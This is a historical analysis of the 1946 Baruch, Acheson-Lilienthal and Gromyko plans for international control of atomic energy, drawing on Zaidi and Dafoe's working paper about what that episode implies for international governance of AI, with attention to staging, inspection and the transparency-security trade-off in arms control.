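# Lessons from the Baruch Plan: What Early Nuclear Diplomacy Suggests About International Control of AI

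## What does the report study, and how would the atomic-control plans have worked?

The Baruch Plan was a US proposal to the United Nations in June 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once a system of control was working, if every other country renounced the right to build them. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan. Neither plan came into force, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. At the time, "international control" meant regulating atomic weapons, and the materials and science behind them, through a treaty or an international body.

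Seventy-five years later, in March 2021, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a working paper on the episode's lessons for governing artificial intelligence (AI). It was published with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) ask whether powerful people, faced with a technology of great promise and catastrophic danger, will set narrow interests aside and cooperate. They chose the nuclear case because governments took the bomb seriously as soon as they learned of it, many influential people thought it threatened civilisation, and rival states were competing over difficult, fast-moving science. The case is also rare in that senior officials in the one state that had the weapon seriously considered giving up their monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe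 rate the interwar proposals for international control of aviation as the next best analogy, and they list many ways AI differs from both.

Zaidi and Dafoe give two cautions about their method. The history is a single case, and one large shock might have changed its outcome, so they put less weight on the outcome than on how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. They also know the American side much better than the Soviet side, because historians have written far less about the Soviet side. Some Soviet papers are now open, and the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from them that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely, without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The thinness of the Soviet record matters most for claims about motives. The 1946 texts of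 the main American proposals are available, and in a few places they differ from Zaidi and Dafoe's summaries.

### From Bohr's appeal to the Soviet test

The idea of international control predates the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and to open negotiations. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. On 15 November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, and on 27 December, in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister joined his American and British counterparts in proposing a UN commission to work out how it would operate.

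The General Assembly created that body, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), on 24 January 1946. The American consultants finished their plan in March, Bernard Baruch presented the official version on 14 June, and the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied on 19 June. The Commission voted on 30 December, and talks continued for almost three more years. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Commission admitted stalemate in May 1948 and the talks were suspended in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

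### The plans of 1944 and 1945

In his memorandum of July 1944, Bohr called for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists across borders. He did not explain how anyone would check compliance, what would happen to existing weapons, or who would control the uranium.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior administrators of American wartime science, made more concrete proposals in a memorandum of September 1944. They expected that other countries could catch up within four years and did not think the United States could corner the raw materials. They therefore advised sharing the science with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

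In November 1945 Bush added a fixed order of stages in which each side would reveal information, accept inspection and give up weapons. First, a UN agency would spread scientific knowledge and secure scientists' access to basic research. Next would come a UN inspection system and a gradual exchange of information on raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps. This order would let the United States, which had the most to lose, see how other countries behaved before it disarmed.

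In December 1945, the State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky took over Bush's scheme and loosened it so that work on one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The American delegation brought this version to Moscow. The resolution that created the UNAEC a month later was stricter. It called for separate stages, with the successful completion of each meant to build the world's confidence before the next began.

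### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It was the most detailed plan of the period.

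They first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously gave it up. A reactor that makes heat for a power station can also make plutonium for a bomb, and much of the route from uranium ore to a weapon is the same as the route to civilian power. If a treaty let nations run mines, separation plants and reactors and forbade only the bomb, inspectors would have to establish what a plant's owners intended to do with its output.

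The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive isotope of uranium from the common one. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able people would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency with only police duties would also fall behind the technology, and could hardly look for a factory built on a principle it didn't know. Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too. The consultants acknowledged that much of this is political judgement, calling their reasons "not merely technical".

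Their solution was to change what the treaty prohibited. If only an international body may lawfully mine uranium, any national mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and discovering one is enough to raise the alarm, even without evidence of a bomb. The same applies to separation plants and plutonium reactors.

This depended on uranium being essential and rich deposits of it being rare. No other natural substance can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only with a good deal of uranium to start it off. The consultants also relied on geologists' advice that rich deposits occur only in very special conditions, so surveyors would have a limited area to watch. But by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the planners believed, as Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and controlling the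 world's mines was no longer workable.

The international body would be the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), a United Nations agency. It would have a monopoly on every activity that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, from obtaining the ore to producing plutonium or uranium-235 and assembling the weapon. The ADA would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would own the separation plants and plutonium reactors, including the existing American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the ADA would research atomic explosives, because the consultants wanted it to learn of new dangers first.

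Many atomic activities would stay in national or private hands. Countries could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, do any research except on explosives, and operate small research reactors. They could also run power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts under licence, using fuel leased from the ADA. The ADA would have to make that fuel in its own reactors, which would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt produced nationally, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain in international hands.

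The plan still included inspection, but in a smaller role. ADA engineers would visit licensed reactors partly as advisers, and ADA geologists would look for illicit mining during their surveys. The consultants suggested that if the ADA found evidence of a suspicious site elsewhere, it might take that evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access.

The planners also prepared for the agreement to break down. A UN guard around an ADA plant could be little more than a token against the host country's army. The ADA would therefore spread its plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the facilities on its soil, others would have similar facilities on theirs. But this would put plants capable of making bomb material into countries that had none. Baruch, who kept the idea, told the UNAEC that a country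 starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized an ADA plant might need twelve months, or much less with secret preparation. The balance would have protected a country only if it hosted such a plant, or had an ally that did, and could act within that time.

Barnard and colleagues specified only part of the sequence for the transition. The ADA would first have to survey the world's raw materials and take control of them. The United States would disclose its secrets in stages: enough theory for the negotiators to understand the proposal, most of the remaining science when the ADA was created, industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and bomb design last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by as much as a year.

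Neither group named a date on which the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop when negotiations opened, or even when the ADA began work. The consultants left the timetable to negotiation. They thought it could affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once in place.

### Denaturing

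The fuel for the licensed power reactors could also be used as the explosive in a bomb, so the consultants proposed to "denature" it. The ADA would mix the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, chosen to spoil the material as an explosive but leave it usable as fuel. Isotopes of the same element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical methods could not remove the added isotope.

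The consultants qualified their claims about denaturing from the start. A country with the right plant and considerable engineering skill could remove the denaturant. Better bomb designs might one day make use of denatured material, though the consultants thought this doubtful. They estimated that a government diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They also wanted the ADA to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities.

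Public discussion soon overstated the safety of denaturing, and twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, wrote a correction. The State Department (1946) published it on 9 April in a press release headed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The scientists estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only months if a country already had such a plant. In some cases denatured material would still make a weapon, though a far less effective one. They concluded that denaturing could add flexibility to a system of control but could not by itself remove the danger.

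Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call denaturing technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium, since the added isotope makes a bomb harder to design but still possible. It is too strong for uranium, because uranium-235 will not make a bomb if it is sufficiently diluted with the common isotope, uranium-238, though an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. The plan could have survived this weakness, but the ADA would have had to move many of the licensed power reactors to the dangerous list and run them itself. Nations would have kept tracers, small research reactors and a much smaller share of atomic power.

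### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. His speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the ADA, its monopoly on explosives research and the spreading of plants among countries, but loosened the terms of ownership. The ADA was to have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and would bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion" in whatever way suited each type of deposit.

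Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as a transfer of mining and refining to private industry. The speech allows that reading, since Baruch promised as little interference as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements, but he did not say who would run the mines. They also write that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process before giving up anything of value. In the speech, however, the survey covers the whole world, and the consultants had already put it first, so any advantage it gave the United States did not originate with Baruch.

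Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment. The consultants had designed a system to give nations early warning and left the response to them. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing an ADA plant and running a dangerous project without a licence. No country would have been able to escape punishment through the veto that the UN Charter gives the five permanent members of the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe include atomic attack among the possible punishments, although Baruch named no particular penalty in his speech.

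Gromyko submitted two papers on 19 June, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered atomic weapons, and the *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). The Gromyko Plan had no ADA. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Under the Security Council, one UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure governments kept the agreement.

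Under the Soviet plan, each state would punish violators through its own laws. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a UNAEC committee on 31 July that the plan also presupposed action by the Security Council, with sanctions if necessary. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
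| Ownership | ADA owns or manages dangerous activities and licenses the rest | No international owner |
| Order of steps | Controls first, in stages, then disarmament | Ban and destruction of weapons first |
| Punishment | Penalties in the treaty for five offences | National laws, with Security Council sanctions possible |
| Veto | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |
| US disarmament | No date; begins once controls and penalties are in effect | Within three months of entry into force |

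### The vote of December 1946

The final vote on the American proposal took place in the UNAEC, not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place it. On 30 December the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled its government that the Commission had that day approved the report before it by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a report for the *New York Herald Tribune*, timed the vote at 3:27 p.m. The ten votes and two abstentions also match the UNAEC's twelve members, which were the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada.

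The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) says the Commission decided by majority, so the two abstentions blocked nothing there. Zaidi and Dafoe write that contemporaries understood the abstentions as an effective veto. That makes sense only as a prediction about the next step, in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto.

The delegates adopted the Commission's first report, which differed slightly from Baruch's speech. Its political recommendations followed, with small changes, a resolution that Baruch had introduced on 5 December. Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system within the framework of the UN Security Council, that its veto clauses contradicted the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. He had conceded some points since June. Kihss reported that he now accepted majority voting for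 the inspection bodies' everyday decisions and defended the veto only over sanctions. The Security Council was still discussing the report in February 1947, and in March it sent the question back to the Commission.

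## How did international control win support, and how did it lose it?

International control went from a physicist's private appeal to official US policy in about two years, then lost most of its American backers within months. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Their first seven lessons concern the American politics behind this gain and loss of support.

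### Why a radical plan became official policy

The plan would have required more of governments than any other serious proposal of its day. Its obligations were more binding, and more intrusive within a country's borders, than any in the UN Charter, and nobody proposed a comparable scheme for any other weapon in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why officials took it seriously anyway. First, many people expected the next major war to be atomic and to destroy whole cities, though they also hoped nuclear science would bring cheap electricity and new medicines. Second, the Second World War had discredited ordinary politics. Third, governments were already building new institutions, such as the UN and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy. Fourth, the scientists who had made the bomb had great prestige and were campaigning for international control.

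The first lesson is that extreme proposals can become policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Both conditions were present in 1945, so this single case cannot show whether fear of the bomb would have been enough without the war.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also had well-placed supporters. Acheson had the backing of much of the State Department, Lilienthal was a prominent liberal, and Oppenheimer brought the support of the scientists. Acheson's committee even included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy. Byrnes, by contrast, had gone to Moscow in December 1945 without involving sceptical members of Congress, who felt slighted and undermined him. According to the congressional study *The Baruch Plan*, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and others repeatedly obtained assurances from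 Truman that the United States would release no atomic information before adequate safeguards existed. Zaidi and Dafoe advise advocates to build broad coalitions and find someone who can hold them together. This advice is sensible, but it rests on one success and one failure, and the successful coalition lasted only a few months.

### The scientists' influence and its limits

Between October and December 1945, about thirty atomic scientists went to Washington to lobby, and the movement reached the public through interviews, articles and radio talks. Inside government, Oppenheimer taught the other members of the Acheson-Lilienthal group about atomic energy and drafted most of the report. Some of them already had experience in the field. Charles Thomas of Monsanto had coordinated the Manhattan Project's work on purifying plutonium, and Harry Winne of General Electric had also taken part in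 the project, so Zaidi and Dafoe exaggerate when they write that the other members knew very little, if anything, about the subject.

The sixth lesson is that politically skilled experts can make policy more effective and more cooperative. Oppenheimer's role in the report supports this, although he also contributed the idea of denaturing, which offered less safety than promised.

Many politicians and diplomats thought the scientists were naive. George Kennan, a State Department official, reported in August 1946 that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman met Oppenheimer in October 1945 and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". He gave Oppenheimer little say in policy beyond the report.

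The scientists were also involved in a dispute over who should run atomic energy at home. The May-Johnson Bill of October 1945 would have given the military control. Most atomic scientists opposed it, while Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it. The law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that American scientists gave far more thought in 1946 to this dispute than to the plans for international control. Those plans therefore received less scrutiny from the people best able to assess them.

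### Supporters who did not much believe in it

Some powerful supporters of international control were what Zaidi and Dafoe call realists, policymakers who see international relations in terms of power and national interest. They tended to think cooperation was futile and to fear the concessions it required more than an arms race. But they could still support negotiations, because control was popular and talks alone might satisfy the public, and because the United States could blame Moscow if the talks failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Others backed Baruch's version because they thought it offered the most the United States could safely concede.

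Most of these benefits came from holding talks, whether or not they led to an agreement. Officials who wanted the benefits had little reason to offer more when the talks stalled. Groves set conditions that few governments would accept. According to Time magazine, he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that inspectors must be able to go "into every man's house" throughout the world. He wanted the United States to keep making bombs, at a cost of about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed.

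There is little evidence that realist support is especially fickle. The main examples are Baruch and, more doubtfully, Truman, whose commitment in early 1946 Zaidi and Dafoe describe as unclear. Idealists also gave up, though later. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer was asking Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor in the negotiations, to have the United States withdraw.

Individual officials also changed their minds, and Henry Stimson, Secretary of War until September 1945, did so several times. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as more liberal rule at home. By June 1945 he thought the concession might be international control itself, or a settlement in Eastern Europe. In July he wanted to make Moscow liberalise as a condition of cooperation. By September he had decided that the Soviet Union would never accept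 that condition and that the bomb was too dangerous for cooperation to wait. He proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, while the West would share peaceful uses and promise not to use its own bombs. When he presented the idea at a meeting, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

Stimson was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this may have freed him to seek a legacy at little personal risk. They advise advocates to look for officials who are leaving office. Their second example, Byrnes, does not support this advice. They write that he was demoted in December 1945 and set up Acheson's committee as one of his final acts, but according to their own biographical notes, he remained Secretary of State until January 1947. Stimson is their only other example, and his growing fear of the bomb could explain his change of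 mind without the retirement. Retiring also meant that he was no longer in the Cabinet to clear up the confusion or press his case.

### Secrecy and the date of the Soviet bomb

Support for control depended partly on how long people expected the American monopoly to last. An official who expected a Soviet bomb in four years had reason to hurry, while one who expected it in twenty could wait. Groves usually estimated twenty years, while Bush and Conant's 1944 memorandum estimated four. *The Baruch Plan* describes a 1945 meeting of Stimson's advisory committee at which a memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years. Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe". The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

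Officials had therefore heard both estimates, but they could not easily judge between them. Groves won arguments by pointing to what his opponents did not know. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to him. Much of Groves's confidence came from a secret effort by the United States and its allies to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed their joint trust controlled 97 per cent of world output. He believed the Soviet Union had only poor ore and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly. Because the buying was secret, few people could test the assumption behind his forecast.

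Besides secrecy, the opinions of American industrialists contributed to the error. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Groves grew more confident as he listened to them. One thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a single type of plant without American knowledge. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in less than a decade even with the complete blueprints.

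People also challenged Groves in public. The Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, thought the country might need only three years to build a bomb. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he scoffed at the estimate of 20 to 60 years that Groves had given a Senate committee. But many outsiders were wrong as well. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) lists forecasts of 1952 from many scientists, 1954 from an engineer writing in *Look* magazine, and 1970 from a few others.

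American officials had very little evidence about the Soviet programme. John Hancock, one of Baruch's advisers, kept a record of a meeting at which Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. Conant had learned nothing about it on a visit to Russia, "and the assumption is that they know nothing". The first judgement from the US intelligence agencies appeared on 31 October 1946, four months after Baruch presented his plan, and took up one paragraph, according to a history published by the CIA.

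Many officials also doubted that a country ruined by war could afford a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report a comparison by Carl Shulman that makes this doubt look weak. In 2011 dollars, Soviet GDP in 1946 was about $665 billion and the Manhattan Project cost about $48 billion. A project of that size would have taken about 7 per cent of one year's Soviet output, or a little under 2 per cent a year over four years.

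These figures are rough, because the GDP number is an estimate for a badly disrupted economy and the cost conversion is based on the rise in production workers' pay. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme may have cost more than the American one. Even at twice the price, a government that made the bomb its top priority could have paid for it. Shortages of ore, engineers and precision industry were better reasons than cost to expect a delay, but Groves overestimated those shortages too.

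### How many bombs?

Groves guarded the size of the American arsenal just as closely. In January 1946 a military planning committee named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the total of 196 first as a requirement and elsewhere as the number the planners assumed the Air Corps had. If it was a requirement, the planners may have known they had far fewer. The actual stock was about seven at the end of 1946, eleven months after the plan, and that figure probably counts sets of parts rather than assembled bombs. The government did not release official figures for these years until 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013).

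The finding that this secrecy damaged planning is among the best supported of the seven lessons, because it rests on several separate episodes as well as the war plan. Curtis LeMay, a senior air force general, complained in 1946 that the service struggled to plan atomic strikes without knowing the number and type of bombs. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, was still protesting the secrecy. In a speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs".

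Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that secrecy hinders cooperation because people who don't know the secret are often more willing to cooperate. The history offers little support for this. Bohr, Bush, Conant, Stimson and Oppenheimer all knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, and all came to favour some form of international control. Polls soon showed that most of the public did not want to share the country's knowledge.

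Zaidi and Dafoe also give examples of secrecy helping diplomacy. It can protect leaders who make friendly gestures that a nationalistic public would punish, as in Richard Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. It also helped the United States and the Soviet Union keep their clashes in the Korean War from escalating. In the first two cases governments concealed their talks, whereas Groves concealed facts that his own government needed to negotiate. A government could keep its talks private and still tell its officials how many bombs it had. Private talks also carry a risk, as Byrnes found when he kept senators at a distance.

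### Public opinion and the spy scandal

In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries. Yet 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep the secret for long and that others would soon build the bomb. In October, 17 per cent supported international control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major powers and other countries to agree "that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon".

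These answers are easier to reconcile than they look, though Zaidi and Dafoe present them as evidence that public opinion was not entirely coherent. People can expect a secret to leak and still not want to give it away. The 67 per cent approved a promise not to use the bomb, which involved no inspectors or international owner and was closer to Stimson's covenant than to the ADA. The answers also depended on wording. *The Baruch Plan* records the State Department's finding that poll questions mentioning both "bomb secrets" and "international control" always drew less approval for control.

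The word "secret" was misleading. Scientists kept explaining that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was industrial. In August 1945 the government had published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. Groves backed its release, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to set limits on what people could discuss openly. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. *The Baruch Plan* argued in 1972 that the report contained too little to help a rival, but later histories cited by Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it did help the Soviet programme.

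Politicians followed the public mood closely. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. By September 1946, Baruch was worrying about even the smallest shifts in support for his plan.

On 3 February 1946 the columnist Drew Pearson revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Support grew for military control of domestic atomic energy, and Truman declined to back civilian control. Some scientists became more cautious about international control as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate staff at Oak Ridge. Groves may have been a source for the press reports, though historians have also suspected the FBI and the Justice Department. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

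The scandal clearly hurt public support for international control, but it did not stop the plan. The consultants finished their report the following month, and Baruch presented his version in June. Congress still chose a civilian commission, but the new law banned the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

### Baruch's appointment

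Truman appointed Baruch on 18 March 1946, while the bill on domestic control was still before Congress. Baruch was a rich man in his seventies, a trusted adviser to presidents of both parties, and acceptable to conservatives. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, according to *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch promised the senators in writing that the United States would sign no treaty and disclose nothing unless safeguards were in place, and that Congress would have to approve any agreement. The appointment won Congress's trust, but even before the talks began, it limited what the American negotiator could offer.

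Baruch's appointment also broke up the coalition behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Acheson's committee and its consultants declined to continue under Baruch, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Most of Baruch's advisers were bankers, and Hancock complained that scientists brought their inflexibility into politics. The scientists' movement disliked the appointment but had no effective response. Truman also soon regretted choosing Baruch.

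Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as one of many examples of their seventh lesson, that governments muddle through more than they follow a grand strategy. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". A wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill on atomic cooperation was so secret that Truman did not know of it when he took office. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow and had to restore them after Truman objected. The lesson is well supported but very general, since most government policy would look disorganised under such close study.

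Baruch's motives are harder to establish. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and Truman later recalled Baruch's need for public recognition. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he may have wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, and to preserve the independence of private business. They also cite a harsher view, that he designed the plan as propaganda. His tougher terms on punishment and the veto fit several of these explanations, so the plan's text doesn't show which is right. Historians largely agree, however, that he and his team thought their offer was the best the country could make, and so did not try harder for a deal. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, expecting the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades.

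## Why did the negotiations fail, and could they have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Some were structural, arising from the balance of power and the technology, and any negotiator would have faced them. Others were choices by particular people, such as Baruch's stand on the veto. The paper's eighth lesson is that a workable scheme is hard to agree on even in a favourable political climate, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have made these negotiations succeed.

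We can't test whether the negotiations would have succeeded without any one of these causes, and the causes were not independent. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the structural obstacles contributed to the confusion in policymaking and to the weak support on both sides. There is good evidence that Stalin was determined to build a bomb, but the claim that no inspection system could have satisfied both governments depends more on theory.

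### Who would give up what, and when

Each side feared making its concessions first. Neither Baruch nor the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants fixed a complete timetable, but together their proposals imply roughly this order:

| Step | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up | If either side then walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Enough theory to explain the plan | Nothing | US keeps its bombs, plants and ore; Soviet Union keeps its secrets and the theory |
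| 2. ADA starts work and surveys ore | Most remaining science; location of its ore | Location of its ore; entry for foreign surveyors | US keeps its bombs and plants and knows where Soviet ore is; Soviet Union keeps the ore and the science |
| 3. ADA takes over mines | Its mines | Its mines | Each can seize the mines on its soil; US still has its bombs |
| 4. ADA takes over plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and industrial know-how | Any plants it has built | US keeps its bombs and can retake its plants; Soviet Union keeps the know-how and can seize any ADA plant on its soil |
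| 5. Disarmament | Its bombs and, last of all, bomb design | Nothing more | Neither has bombs; both have the knowledge and any ADA plants on their soil |

The United States would have kept a usable weapon until the fifth step. The consultants did not say whether the bombs would then be scrapped or become UN property, probably because Americans disagreed about it.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked this sequence in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its progress in atomic science and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the world. Yet, he wrote, it was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

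The Department of Commerce published the letter on 18 September because it was about to leak. According to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from that month, Wallace wanted Truman to seek an accord even though Moscow might stall until it had caught up. Truman demanded his resignation on 20 September. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record that in October Baruch told the press that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", and that Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

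Wallace was right about the bombs but understated what the United States would reveal early. The United States would have started disclosing scientific information before the survey, and it could not have taken that information back the way a government can take back a mine. Still, the first disclosure might have saved a rival a year, which was worth much less than having bombs.

*Pravda* raised the same problem in the Soviet press's first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Gromyko Plan reversed the order, so that the United States would have disarmed before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Zaidi and Dafoe add that staging is harder still when the two sides disagree about what each step is worth. An American who believed Groves about the poor quality of Soviet ore would have thought the survey a small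 request, but it meant that Moscow had to show foreigners the supply on which its bomb programme depended.

### Monitoring without exposing the monitored state

Inspection created another structural obstacle. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain it with a model of two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, the first state receives a reward for not arming and loses it if the other state catches it cheating. With their notation slightly shortened, the deal deters secret arming if

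δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. S is the total value of the deal to the two states compared with its collapse, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises the left side, so the deal holds once τ reaches a minimum level.

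There can also be a maximum level of inspection that a deal can survive. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where the other weapons are, how to attack them, or how to help a coup. With enough access, the monitoring state would do better by using this information than by keeping the deal. If inspectors need an 80 per cent chance of catching a secret programme, but the access needed for a 50 per cent chance already makes an attack tempting, then no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Without it, a deal is always possible in their model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state loses nothing by opening up further.

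In one of their cases, negotiators overcame the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

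Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder when states can monitor each other from outside, when their societies are open, or when both trust a third party to inspect. Conditions in 1946 were bad on all three counts. There were no spy satellites, and the Soviet Union was a closed country whose leader opposed foreign missions on its soil. The ADA would have been the third party, but Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American". Later experience shows that such a fear can be reasonable. In the 1990s the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

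By making every national mine and plutonium reactor illegal, the consultants did reduce how closely inspectors would need to look at each one. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by also banning civilian motor vehicles, at great cost to their economies. But the ADA's surveyors would still have had to travel widely through Soviet territory to find illegal mines.

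Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have told the United States enough without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. A later theory, from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), suggests that the technology was not the main reason for this difficulty. They argue that a deal needs more inspection when outsiders have more trouble telling a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Inspectors will also see more unrelated secrets if the technology is spread widely through the armed forces and the economy.

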